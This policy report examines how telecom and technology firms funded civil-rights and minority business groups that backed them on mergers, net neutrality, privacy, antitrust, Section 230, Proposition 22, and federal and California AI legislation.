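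According to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of the platforms, Woolfolk took part in a Google program for advocates, and Google's Washington office hosted Full Color Future's launch in November 2017. His essay suited Google, but those ties do not show that Google asked for it. The think tank later worked with the NAACP, the National Action Network, Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the National Consumers League on a list of "non-negotiables" for a strong privacy law. Full Color Future's *Digital Privacy & Civil Rights* calls for limits on data collection, opt-in consent and a right to refuse automated decisions about jobs, credit or health. A company that depends on targeted advertising would not welcome the first two.

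### Civil-rights groups for a strong federal law

Other civil-rights organizations thought weak privacy law was the greater danger to the same communities. In California, a coalition of civil-rights, racial-justice and immigrants' rights groups sponsored AB 1760, a bill to strengthen the 2018 law. Twenty-four for-profit technology companies were also sponsors, according to the ACLU of Southern California.

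In May 2022, 57 organizations asked the leaders of Congress for a ban on using personal data to discriminate, and for tests for bias in automated decisions about housing, jobs, education and credit (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online*, 2022). Their positions on the states and on enforcement differed most from those in the letter that MMTC and others had sent in 2018.

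| | May 2018 letter | May 2022 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50, including five minority chambers of commerce | 57, with no minority chambers |
| State laws | Rules should not vary by state | Congress should preserve state civil-rights laws and other important protections |
| Enforcement | "One referee," rights of recourse, no forced arbitration | The FTC, state attorneys general and lawsuits by individuals |
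| Discrimination | Apply existing laws to algorithms and review their effects | Ban discriminatory uses of data and test automated systems for bias |

Only the National Urban League, the Japanese American Citizens League and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law signed both. The chambers' absence in 2022 does not show that they opposed the principles, and nobody has published a list of the invited groups. But the right to sue matters a great deal to a civil-rights organization that brings cases, while a chamber's members are more likely to be defendants.

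The National Urban League had received large sums from AT&T and Comcast, yet it supported letting individuals sue, which companies generally oppose. Some signatories of the 2022 letter also received money from platforms. Bloomberg Law traced $1.5 million from Google and Facebook to seven nonprofits working on privacy over 18 months ending in 2018, including one signatory, the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another signatory, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, received at least $100,000 each from Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025).

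A House committee approved a federal privacy bill with anti-discrimination rules in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. In 2024 a revised draft of a successor bill dropped those rules. The National Urban League, UnidosUS and others asked the committee to delay its vote until it restored the rules, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Civil society organizations urge markup delay for privacy bill*. The committee canceled the vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

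### Antitrust bills and the platforms' allies

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. It could change where Amazon displays its own brand or how Google presents its maps. Thirteen organizations objected in June 2021. They were trade associations, free-market groups and policy institutes, and none represented minority communities. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* found links between nearly all of them and the companies the bill targeted.

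By 2022 lawmakers were also hearing from Black and Hispanic business groups. Politico's Emily Birnbaum reported in *Tech Giants Recruit Defenders Among Communities Of Color* that at least six groups making the platforms' arguments received funding from Google, Amazon or Meta, or had close partnerships with them. The groups said that antitrust bills would hurt Hispanic business owners and Black-owned newspapers. They compared a bill against counterfeit goods to voter ID laws, presumably because it would make online sellers prove their identity. The platforms and their trade associations then amplified these messages.

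The U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about technology legislation on January 18, 2022, two days before the committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6. The chamber argued that Hispanic businesses had adopted digital tools faster than others and now relied on them to reach customers, so regulation could take "a lifeline away" from vulnerable businesses. It did not name a bill or explain how any provision would cause that harm. It accepted that some regulation was needed but asked for more research and outreach first.

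The compliance-cost argument is much weaker here than on privacy. The current version of the bill covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue that also reach at least 34 percent of US households or monthly users, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*. One such platform takes in more than a fifth of what the Hispanic Chamber says all Hispanic-owned businesses contribute together:

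175 / 800 ≈ 22 percent

The bill would impose no requirements on any minority-owned business on the chamber's lists. It could hurt them only indirectly, if the platforms responded by charging for free tools or making them worse. But it would also prohibit platforms from misusing sellers' private data to copy their products. The bill's supporters estimate that Amazon's fees now take 45 to 50 cents of every dollar that outside sellers earn on its site, up from 19 cents in 2014. A minority-owned shop that sells through Amazon therefore has interests on both sides, but the chamber's letter discussed only one.

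The platforms also used groups whose funding was harder to see. Three people familiar with the Competitiveness Coalition's funding told Birnbaum that Amazon had given more than $1 million to the group, which presented itself as a grassroots voice for taxpayers (*Amazon secretly funds new coalition opposing tech regulation*). That coalition and the minority business groups were part of a campaign that also included almost $95 million in lobbying by the companies and their trade groups since 2021 (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022, *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight*).

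The bill never reached the Senate floor in 2022. Grassley and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a revised version with four other sponsors on June 10, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) noted that the industry had declared its opposition before the announcement. A day later, a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated a version of the cost argument, writing in *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026) that the bill would raise costs for startups and small developers. If Congress does not enact the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

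Some groups that have taken platform money support the bill. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), which had taken money from Google and Facebook, praised the senators for reintroducing it, and Public Knowledge supports it too. Both groups also have other donors, and Public Knowledge's include the search engine DuckDuckGo and the review site Yelp, which compete with Google. A minority chamber that relies on a few large sponsors may find it harder to disagree with one of them.

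### Google's Next Gen Policy Leaders

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Around 2020, politicians in both parties wanted to weaken it. Google's allies argued that weakening it would silence people of color, who had used the platforms to publish and organize without anyone's permission.

In 2016 Chanelle Hardy, a Google employee who had worked for FCC Commissioner Mignon Clyburn, started a program called Next Gen Policy Leaders. The Tech Transparency Project, whose parent organization had received funding from Google's rival Oracle, obtained some of the program's documents. A 2020 list named 82 participants, and the group identified five more. All were people of color who worked in policy, communications, law or activism. At least 49 had ties to lobbying firms, federal agencies, congressional offices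 or other policy organizations.

Google invited participants to events with Democratic members of Congress and appears to have trained them to write opinion articles. In 2021 the program invited speakers to a summit and suggested talking points, including that its members "oppose limitations on speech and creativity particularly for creatives and entrepreneurs of color." An internal presentation listed 360 meetings with congressional offices and policymakers over two and a half years, an average of about four per participant if that count is right. It also listed 290 panel appearances and at least 106 written works on technology policy. But many participants already worked in policy and would have met with officials and written articles anyway.

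Several participants publicly defended Section 230 without mentioning the program. In November 2020 David Johns, who led the National Black Justice Coalition, which had received Google funding, argued in Morning Consult against changing the law. He warned Democrats that they might help Republicans make the internet less safe for communities like his. Johns then discussed the issue on a podcast hosted by Joe Miller, another participant. Alejandro Roark, who led HTTP, told Miller that month that without Section 230, technology companies would have censored content about Black Lives Matter. Neither guest disclosed a connection to Google.

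Miller said the program's leaders had no part in his choice of guests, and that he was more likely to mention the affiliation if guests included it in their biographies. A few other participants said Google had not influenced them, while most of the people the watchdog named did not reply or declined to comment. The watchdog found no sign that Google required anyone to support its positions. Johns and Roark led organizations with their own reasons to care about online speech, and they may well have held these views before they joined. Readers would still have wanted to know about the connection, since Google had a lot of money at stake.

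Roark's argument is reasonable, because a platform that could be sued over users' posts would probably delete more of them, including posts that accuse the police of misconduct. But immunity from such suits also protects platforms that spread harassment and hate. Color of Change, which takes no corporate donations, wanted "well-vetted and targeted amendments" that would make platforms responsible for reducing harm from content they profit from. So people who cared about Black activists could disagree about the law.

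The Tech Transparency Project also tested whether the program had kept critics quiet. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a prominent Black AI ethics researcher, after a dispute over a paper. Almost 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, signed a letter of protest. Only one of the program's 87 participants signed, and the watchdog found hardly any other comment from them. Given their interest in diversity, their silence suggests the program may have discouraged criticism. But the watchdog did not compare them with similar people outside the program, and most policy professionals did not sign the letter either.

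One participant, Chris Lewis, was the president of Public Knowledge, which supported the antitrust legislation, the bill that mattered most to Google, while taking the company's money. Like the NAACP when it criticized Comcast in 2019, Public Knowledge could oppose a donor on an issue central to its work. Google may have gained more from participants who had no settled view on technology law before the program introduced them to it.

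### Google's shorter list of funded groups

Google publishes a list of the organizations that receive its largest contributions. In early 2025 it removed 214 names and added 101, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025). It removed 58 groups connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, including the African American Community Service Agency and the Latino Leadership Alliance. It added only 15 such groups, and their number on the list fell by more than half.

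The watchdog classified groups by searching their mission statements for terms that the Trump administration had reportedly told agencies to avoid, including "race," "activism" and "women." This method also captured the National Network to End Domestic Violence, so not all 58 were civil-rights or minority business groups. A group's removal from the list also does not prove that Google stopped funding it. Google told CNBC that it had given the domestic violence network $75,000 in 2024, but did not explain why the network was no longer listed.

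Google said it supports hundreds of groups across the political spectrum that "advocate for pro-innovation policies," and that the list changes each year depending on where contributions will have the most impact. The list shrank around the time Google ended its diversity hiring goals, and while other companies were dropping diversity programs to win the FCC's approval for mergers. If Google did stop funding the groups, the timing suggests that some of them had been more useful to it when Democrats controlled Washington.

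## How much the support changed the outcome

Firms got the result they wanted in six of nine decisions in which civil-rights organizations, minority business groups or charities publicly supported them. In all nine, something other than that support could explain the result.

| Decision | Support for the firms | Result for the firms | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, 2011 | Endorsements after diversity agreements | Won | The FCC could deal with the harms by attaching conditions |
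| AT&T's bid for T-Mobile, 2011 | Letters from grant recipients | Lost | The market would have lost one of four national carriers |
| California's telephone bill, SB 1161, 2012 | Public backing from minority groups | Won | AT&T spent $1.9 million on lobbying |
| Title II for broadband, 2015 | Joint filings | Lost | Democrats controlled the FCC |
| Broadband privacy rules, 2016 | Joint filing | Lost | Democrats controlled the FCC |
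| Repeal of Title II, 2017 | Joint filings | Won | Republicans controlled the FCC |
| T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, 2019 | Diversity agreement | Won | The FCC's chairman was already in favor |
| Proposition 22, 2020 | Endorsements, one from a paid consultant | Won | The companies spent about $205 million |
| Senate antitrust bill on large platforms, 2022 | Letters and statements from minority business groups | Won | The industry spent almost $95 million on lobbying |

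### Lobbying, advertising and the choice of fights

Firms rarely ask for a group's support without also lobbying, advertising or going to court, so the effect of that support is hard to isolate. In rulemaking, researchers have found that public comments predict changes in policy, particularly when the senders have more resources. But as Libgober (2023) points out, firms also meet extensively with regulators, often before the agency publishes its proposal, and the meetings leave few written records. A company may have won its main concession before the proposal appears. If it wins another one later, researchers may credit the comment letters, because they have no record of what the company's lawyers said in the meetings.

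Firms also choose where to seek support. A company that expects to win may collect endorsements to help officials justify a decision they already favor. T-Mobile signed its diversity agreement five months after the FCC's chairman backed the Sprint merger. Such choices make support look more effective than it is. But a company at risk of losing may collect more endorsements than usual, as AT&T did when it faced a large breakup fee, which makes support look less effective. Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger, so even a table with many more cases would not yield a reliable success rate.

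Failed campaigns probably also get more attention than successful ones. AT&T's is the best documented partly because the fight lasted nine months, which gave reporters and rival companies time to look into it, and because the FCC released its staff's analysis when the companies withdrew. Reporters have little to investigate when a small grant is followed by a friendly letter and a quick approval.

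For Proposition 22, arithmetic can at least set a limit on what one endorsement did. The measure won 58.6 percent of the vote, so a tie would have required 8.6 percent of all voters to switch from yes to no:

8.6 / 58.6 ≈ 14.7 percent

For Alice Huffman's endorsement to have decided the result, about one yes voter in seven would have had to vote yes only because of it. Black residents make up roughly 6 percent of California's population, so the endorsement could not have decided the result through Black voters alone, even if it had persuaded every one of them. It would also have had to reassure many voters of other races that the measure was fair to Black workers. That may have been its main purpose, and polls of Black voters would not detect that effect.

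Those voters also received other campaign messages. The Los Angeles Times (2020) described a pop-up in Uber's app that warned riders of longer waits and higher prices if the measure failed, and riders had to tap "confirm" before they could order a car. Campaigns of this kind can change results without help from civil-rights groups. In a 2008 field experiment that covered about 18 percent of Oregon's households, Todd Rogers of Harvard and a colleague randomly varied which precincts received a political committee's mail about ballot measures. The mail changed how people voted but not whether they voted, and the results suggest that two measures would have passed without it.

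### Net neutrality as a test

The net neutrality filings come closest to a controlled comparison, because MMTC made a similar argument to the same agency twice. In 2014, MMTC and about 45 other organizations opposed Title II regulation of broadband, but the FCC adopted it the next February. In 2017, MMTC opposed Title II again with 13 others, a coalition less than a third as large, and the FCC repealed it that December. Both votes were 3 to 2 along party lines.

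The groups were in a very strong position in 2014. MMTC's founder, David Honig, said most of the nation's major minority organizations were with him, including the NAACP, the National Urban League and LULAC, according to Next TV's *Net Neutrality Gets New 'Title'*. The FCC chairman, Tom Wheeler, was a Democrat, whose party had good reason to care about their views, and they were asking him only to keep his own first proposal. But he abandoned it after months of public pressure and after President Obama called for Title II that November.

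In 2017 the FCC used the groups' reasoning in its repeal order, which promised to promote broadband construction and move "closer to the goal of eliminating the digital divide." But the chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against Title II as a commissioner in 2015, so he did not need MMTC to persuade him. The FCC went ahead with repeal even though the Voices for Internet Freedom Coalition, which also represented people of color, told it to stop and said repeal would disproportionately harm them.

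In 2017, MMTC got its way only where it already agreed with Pai. He refused its request to keep enforceable rules under Section 706. The groups may have influenced some details in 2014, when the FCC took up Honig's idea of handling complaints the way the government handles job-discrimination claims, but that falls far short of changing the decision on Title II.

Net neutrality is a limited test of how much outside support matters, because commissioners of both parties already had firm positions, and support should matter least when officials have made up their minds. A legislator who has never thought about telephone regulation might give more weight to a letter from the local NAACP, as California's legislators may have done with SB 1161.

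### Research on mixed coalitions

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom to see whether those uniting different kinds of groups were more likely to get the policy they wanted. More diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often on issues that drew many advocates, but tended to succeed less often on issues that drew few. Junk argues that policymakers worry about a backlash when many people are watching, and that outside pressure helps unlike partners work together. On issues that draw little attention, the difficulty of cooperating may outweigh the benefit.

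Geoff Lorenz studied which bills congressional committees take up, an earlier stage of lawmaking. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he describes data on groups' public positions for and against more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. Committee chairs were more likely to take up bills whose supporters represented many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, they were less likely to take up bills with large coalitions than bills with small ones, and contributions from political action committees had no statistically significant link to a bill's chances. Diverse support mattered more under divided government, presumably because a bill then needed backing from more kinds of legislators.

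His finding suggests why a telephone company would rather add one civil-rights group than ten more telephone companies. A common measure of diversity takes the share of each type of group in a coalition, squares the shares, adds them and subtracts the total from 1. Ten telephone companies score zero, and so would twenty. A coalition of five telephone companies, three civil-rights groups and two minority chambers scores much higher:

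1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62

The closest evidence for federal agencies is Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), which covers comments signed jointly by several organizations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar measured influence by how much of a comment's wording appeared in the final rule, since agencies often copy the language that commenters suggest, as she explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Coalitions of different types of organization, such as a business and an advocacy group, had significantly more influence. Coalitions that were bipartisan, included businesses or had richer members had no such advantage. Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted less attention, which is roughly the opposite of Junk's result. The two studied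 different institutions and measured success differently, so both may be right.

Her sample is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to technology firms. She chose the interest groups first and then collected the rules they had commented on, so the rules do not represent all federal rulemaking. Businesses and unions were the least likely to join coalitions. This fits the AT&T and Comcast cases, in which the companies filed their own papers and civil-rights groups wrote separately to support them. A study of co-signed comments would count the groups' letter as a coalition of civil-rights organizations and leave out the company behind it.

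None of the three studies separates coalitions whose members a firm had paid from other coalitions. *Hall of Mirrors* did track firms' payments to groups, but it measured how much attention an agency gave a company's comment, not whether the company got its way. Groups also work together for reasons other than payment. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that groups decide whether to join mainly on factors such as shared ideology and the prominence of the issue. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) found that groups representing women, people of color and the poor use coalitions to speak for members who face several disadvantages at once, whom the groups often neglect when acting alone.

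Whether payment would weaken a mixed coalition's advantage depends on why the advantage exists. Officials may treat the coalition as evidence of broad support, because dissimilar groups take on expenses and risk their reputations by working together. If a firm covers those expenses, an official who learns of the payment should give the groups' agreement less weight. The coalition may instead provide political cover, because an official can point to the NAACP when critics say a decision hurts Black customers. That works even if the official knows about the grant, as long as the public does not. AT&T chose allies whose support could make Democrats hesitate to attack its merger, which fits this second explanation better.

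### When the funding becomes known

Most experiments on exposing hidden sponsors concern front groups. In *Poisoning the Well*, the sociologists Walker and Le told survey respondents about a local advocacy organization that turned out to be a front, for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. In both experiments, respondents then trusted advocacy groups in general significantly less, including groups that had done nothing wrong. In a study by Lock and Seele, people considered a fictional organization that faked a grassroots movement barely trustworthy or authentic.

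These results probably overstate the harm to a group like the National Urban League, because Walker and Le's front organization had no independent existence, while the League has members, a long history and its own reasons for its positions. Still, their finding that distrust spreads suggests one group's paid endorsement could make voters and officials doubt unpaid groups that support the same cause.

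In *Reading the Fine Print*, Lesenyie (2016) tested how much an advertisement's sponsor matters to people by varying the sponsor and the disclosure in ads about ballot measures. When the notice gave only the sponsor's name, unknown groups were as persuasive as well-known, credible ones. A significant number of people rejected the argument when the sponsor was a group they did not find credible. A campaign can therefore invent a group with a pleasant name and do about as well with voters as it would with an established ally, which may be why the Proposition 22 campaign bought space in voter guides from groups that did not exist. An established organization is more useful when the audience is a regulator or legislator who knows the local groups.

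Disclosing donors' names can weaken an advertisement. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain*, Dowling and Wichowsky showed participants an unknown group's attack on a candidate. Participants who were told the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate. In *Following the Money?*, Boudreau and MacKenzie found that telling respondents about the donors behind real ballot measures shifted opinion overall, though mainly among people who knew more about politics.

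Primo, in *Information at the Margin* (2013), found much less. He showed a hypothetical ballot measure on immigration and taxes to 1,066 registered voters in Florida. Some voted at once, while others could first read news articles, a voter guide and advertisements. Information from disclosure laws added very little to what voters could learn about interest groups' positions from these other sources. The Institute for Justice, which brings lawsuits against disclosure laws, paid for the survey, and Primo used it as an expert witness in such cases. His result is plausible, since groups usually announce their positions. But it does not apply well to paid endorsements, where the endorser's position is public but voters don't know about the payment.

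None of these experiments tested how people react when they learn that an established civil-rights organization has taken money from the company it endorsed. Such a test would be the most useful, ideally with legislators' or regulators' staff as well as voters, and it would not be hard to design.

### Four conditions for useful support

The cases and the research suggest that a group's support is most likely to help a firm when the group's members have a plausible stake, the decision maker values the group's approval, comparable groups do not publicly disagree, and the funding goes unnoticed until the decision. Each condition has evidence against it, and the alternative explanations in the table apply here too.

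Proposition 22 supports the idea that a group's members need a stake in the outcome for its support to matter. Most of Lyft's drivers belonged to racial minorities, so the state NAACP had an obvious reason to take a position. GLAAD had little reason to care about a telephone merger, and its endorsement collapsed within weeks of the first criticism. The antitrust bill is a harder case because it never reached the Senate floor, even though minority-owned businesses had at most an indirect stake in it. A group may not need much of a stake when a firm only wants to delay a bill, because legislators can let the bill die without defending their reasons.

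The decision maker's attitude mattered most clearly for diversity agreements. Mignon Clyburn welcomed Comcast's agreement in 2011, while T-Mobile dropped its own commitments in 2025 under an FCC chairman who opposed them. Net neutrality fits this pattern poorly, as officials can want a group's approval but care more about something else. The groups lost before a Democratic majority that had reason to value their approval and won before a Republican majority that had less reason to.

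Public disagreement among civil-rights groups seems to free officials to choose either side more than it pushes them toward one. It may have hurt the firms in 2014, when Next TV's *Some Diversity Groups Diverge Over Net Neutrality* reported a split among minority organizations. The split let Wheeler adopt Title II and still point to support from communities of color. Pai faced the same division in 2017 and ignored it. In California, Color of Change and some NAACP branch leaders openly opposed the NAACP state conference's endorsements, and Proposition 22 still won by 17 points.

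The best evidence that hidden funding helps comes from Florida, where the NAACP conference's director did not acknowledge the conditions on the utilities' money until after regulators had cited the conference's comments. In two other cases, the firms won even though reporters had published the funding before the decision. KQED described the payments to Huffman's firm in September 2020, about six weeks before the vote. The Center for Public Integrity traced MMTC's telecom donors in 2013, four years before the repeal of Title II. Exposure mainly hurt the endorsers. GLAAD lost its president. Uber and Lyft kept the law Huffman had endorsed, while she resigned soon after the election, though she cited her health.

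## Which groups took sides on state AI laws and frontier AI safety bills

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a House-passed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Three national chambers of commerce for minority-owned businesses asked senators to keep the ban. The NAACP, LULAC, the National Urban League and the National Action Network asked senators to remove it, although all four had sided with telephone or cable companies in earlier fights. Both sides wrote about everyday uses of AI, such as screening tenants or keeping a small firm's books. The ban would also have covered state laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes, but these groups have said much less about those laws.

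### Two kinds of law under one ban

Algorithmic-discrimination laws cover automated decisions about people. The best-known, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. An employer or landlord can break such a law by using another company's software, so the duties may reach fairly small businesses.

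California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, puts duties on companies that develop the most capable models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

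SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

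The compliance-cost argument that minority chambers made against privacy laws hardly applies to a law like this. The average Hispanic-owned business, with about $160,000 a year in revenue, would have to grow more than 3,000-fold to reach SB 53's threshold:

500,000,000 / 160,000 = 3,125

The ten-year ban in H.R. 1, a budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered both Colorado's act, which regulated automated decisions, and frontier laws, which regulate models. But no state had a frontier law in force that June. Newsom had vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 was still before the state's legislature. New York's legislature was just passing the RAISE Act. So groups listing the laws the ban would block started with the discrimination laws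 that already existed.

### Two letters to the Senate

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) and 59 other organizations opposed the ban in a June 12 letter, *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*. They wrote that facial recognition systems had misidentified at least seven people, six of them Black, and that the ban might void laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require testing or accuracy standards for such systems. They also said that automated screening had recommended that landlords reject qualified Black and Latino renters, and that other software had cut disabled people off from public benefits. The groups feared that the ban would also prevent states from using their ordinary civil-rights laws against discrimination by a computer.

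The signatories mentioned sexual images made without consent and scams against the elderly, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They acknowledged that they were still debating many of the state bills. They were defending the states' power to legislate, and several might have opposed a given statute.

On June 27, U.S. Black Chambers (2025), the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the National Asian/Pacific Islander American Chamber of Commerce and Entrepreneurship asked Congress to keep the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Two associations of women in business and two general small-business groups also signed. They wrote that AI helps small firms match larger competitors in bookkeeping, fraud detection and customer service, and that state laws with different definitions and deadlines would make this harder. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, a quarter of small businesses had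 already given legal worries as their reason for not using AI. The groups wanted Congress to use the ten years to write a national law, but the ban would have taken effect whether or not Congress wrote one.

The seven signatories did not mention minority-owned businesses or discrimination by AI. They came closest in a sentence about "structural gaps in access to capital, labor, and scale," which they said were a problem especially for rural businesses. Only the names of three of them connected the ban with minority communities.

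Their most specific figure was a cost of $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year of California's rules on automated decisions. They noted that the estimate predated amendments that made the rules less burdensome. California wrote those rules under its privacy law, which exempts nearly all small businesses. For a company just above that law's $25 million revenue threshold, the higher figure would be a small expense:

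32,810 / 25,000,000 ≈ 0.13 percent

The groups also warned that costs would grow "exponentially" if every state passed its own law. At most, a company's costs would be the sum of what it spent to comply in each state where it did business. The survey result is better evidence for their position, because owners who are unsure whether a law covers them may avoid AI even if they are exempt.

The chambers were repeating the general position of American business. On June 9 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had sent Senate leaders a letter from more than 100 associations, including two Hispanic chambers in California, that cited the same survey figure and gave the same warning about a patchwork of state laws. The chambers seem to have already agreed with this position, though the similarity doesn't rule out a request from a sponsor.

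Many of the organizations on the Leadership Conference's side, including the NAACP, LULAC and the National Urban League, had backed telecom companies on mergers or net neutrality. Color of Change and the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which had opposed several of these groups on net neutrality, signed the letter with them.

The Senate's version of the ban gave the older groups a particular reason to change sides, because it made states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money. In the net neutrality fights, some of these groups had warned that regulation would slow the spread of broadband to poor and minority communities. In 2025 the bill itself linked regulation and broadband, and the groups called this "a false choice." The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which works to get poor households online, also signed.

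No minority chamber signed the Leadership Conference's letter, just as none had signed the civil-rights coalition's privacy letter in 2022.

On July 1, four days after the chambers wrote, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators could have cited the chambers in favor of keeping the ban or the NAACP in favor of removing it. The margin was so wide that no single letter can have been decisive, but support from three national minority chambers was not enough to make the ban acceptable to the Senate.

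### What the firms gave the signatories

Corporate funding is better documented for the ban's opponents than for its supporters. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had given millions to the NAACP, the National Urban League and LULAC, though most of the known grants are more than a decade old. Two other signatories of the Leadership Conference's letter, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had taken money from Google and Meta.

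Google and Meta are among the 41 entries on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* for the ban, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the trade groups NetChoice and TechNet, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology were therefore opposing their own donors. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon are not on the list, so there is no similar evidence that the older civil-rights organizations were opposing theirs. These organizations' opposition to the ban shows that they would not follow the technology industry on AI, but not whether they would have resisted a telecom donor.

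No AI company is publicly known to have paid any of the seven business groups for their letter. Chambers of commerce do not have to disclose their sponsors, so an ordinary sponsorship would probably not be public. Birnbaum's 2022 report on the platforms' ties to their defenders in communities of color is a reason to ask about similar ties in 2025, but it is not evidence about the letter.

The one documented connection is indirect. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Americans for Tax Reform are both on the 2025 list of politically active groups that Google funds most and on the Senate committee's list of the ban's supporters. The seven business groups linked their California cost estimate to an article that AEI had published. This traces the argument to AEI, but AEI has many other donors and generally favors light regulation, so Google need not have had any part in passing it on.

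### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the first of the three frontier bills, to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

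Thirty-nine organizations and companies registered their support for SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most were AI safety groups and small AI companies. The only one that represents a minority community was the Latino Community Foundation, a California grantmaker, and the analysis does not include its reasons. Two of the bill's backers, Economic Security Project Action (a co-sponsor) and the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), later joined the civil-rights coalition against the ten-year ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had wanted amendments before it would support the bill, also joined the coalition.

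The 19 registered opponents of SB 1047 were mostly trade associations. They included the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses but none of California's Black, Hispanic or Asian chambers of commerce, which had joined business campaigns over the state's privacy laws a few years earlier. This time the industry had startups speak for small business. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes how Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters and how the startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter from founders. Both said they spoke for "the little guy," although the bill covered only very expensive models and both owned stakes in OpenAI.

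In August eight technology and business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would impose real costs to address theoretical dangers. The Chamber of Progress called them "a diverse coalition" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The coalition included free-market institutes and regional business councils but no minority organization.

The industry's most serious argument on behalf of small firms was that SB 1047 could harm them indirectly. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, wrote to Newsom on September 6 with 13 other groups. They objected that the bill would make developers liable for harm done with altered copies of their models, even when someone else had made the alterations. Developers might then stop releasing models for others to modify, and startups that build on such models would lose access to them. The National Association of Women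 Business Owners' California organization signed the letter, and the national association was one of the seven groups that backed the ten-year ban the next year.

AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford joined companies in opposing SB 1047 and wrote letters against it, according to CalChamber (2024). Small firms' access to open models was a legitimate concern, but the issue was liability for other people's changes, which legislators could have addressed without giving up the safety plan requirement. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that regulation should rest on evidence and be able to change with the technology.

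### SB 53

Wiener's second bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and relied on disclosure. Its sponsors were the youth-led group Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than 50 supporters are listed, including labor unions, children's advocates and the AI developer Anthropic. Neither the Assembly committee's list nor the one the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified that September includes the NAACP, LULAC, the Urban League or any minority chamber of commerce as a supporter or opponent.

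The closest link to the civil-rights coalition was through groups that work on technology and economic fairness. TechEquity Action supported SB 53, and the Leadership Conference had cited TechEquity's study of tenant screening in its letter to the Senate. The Center for Digital Democracy supported the bill and signed the letter. The University of California also supported the bill and had its own interest in it, because the bill proposed a public computing cluster for AI research, to be located at the university if possible.

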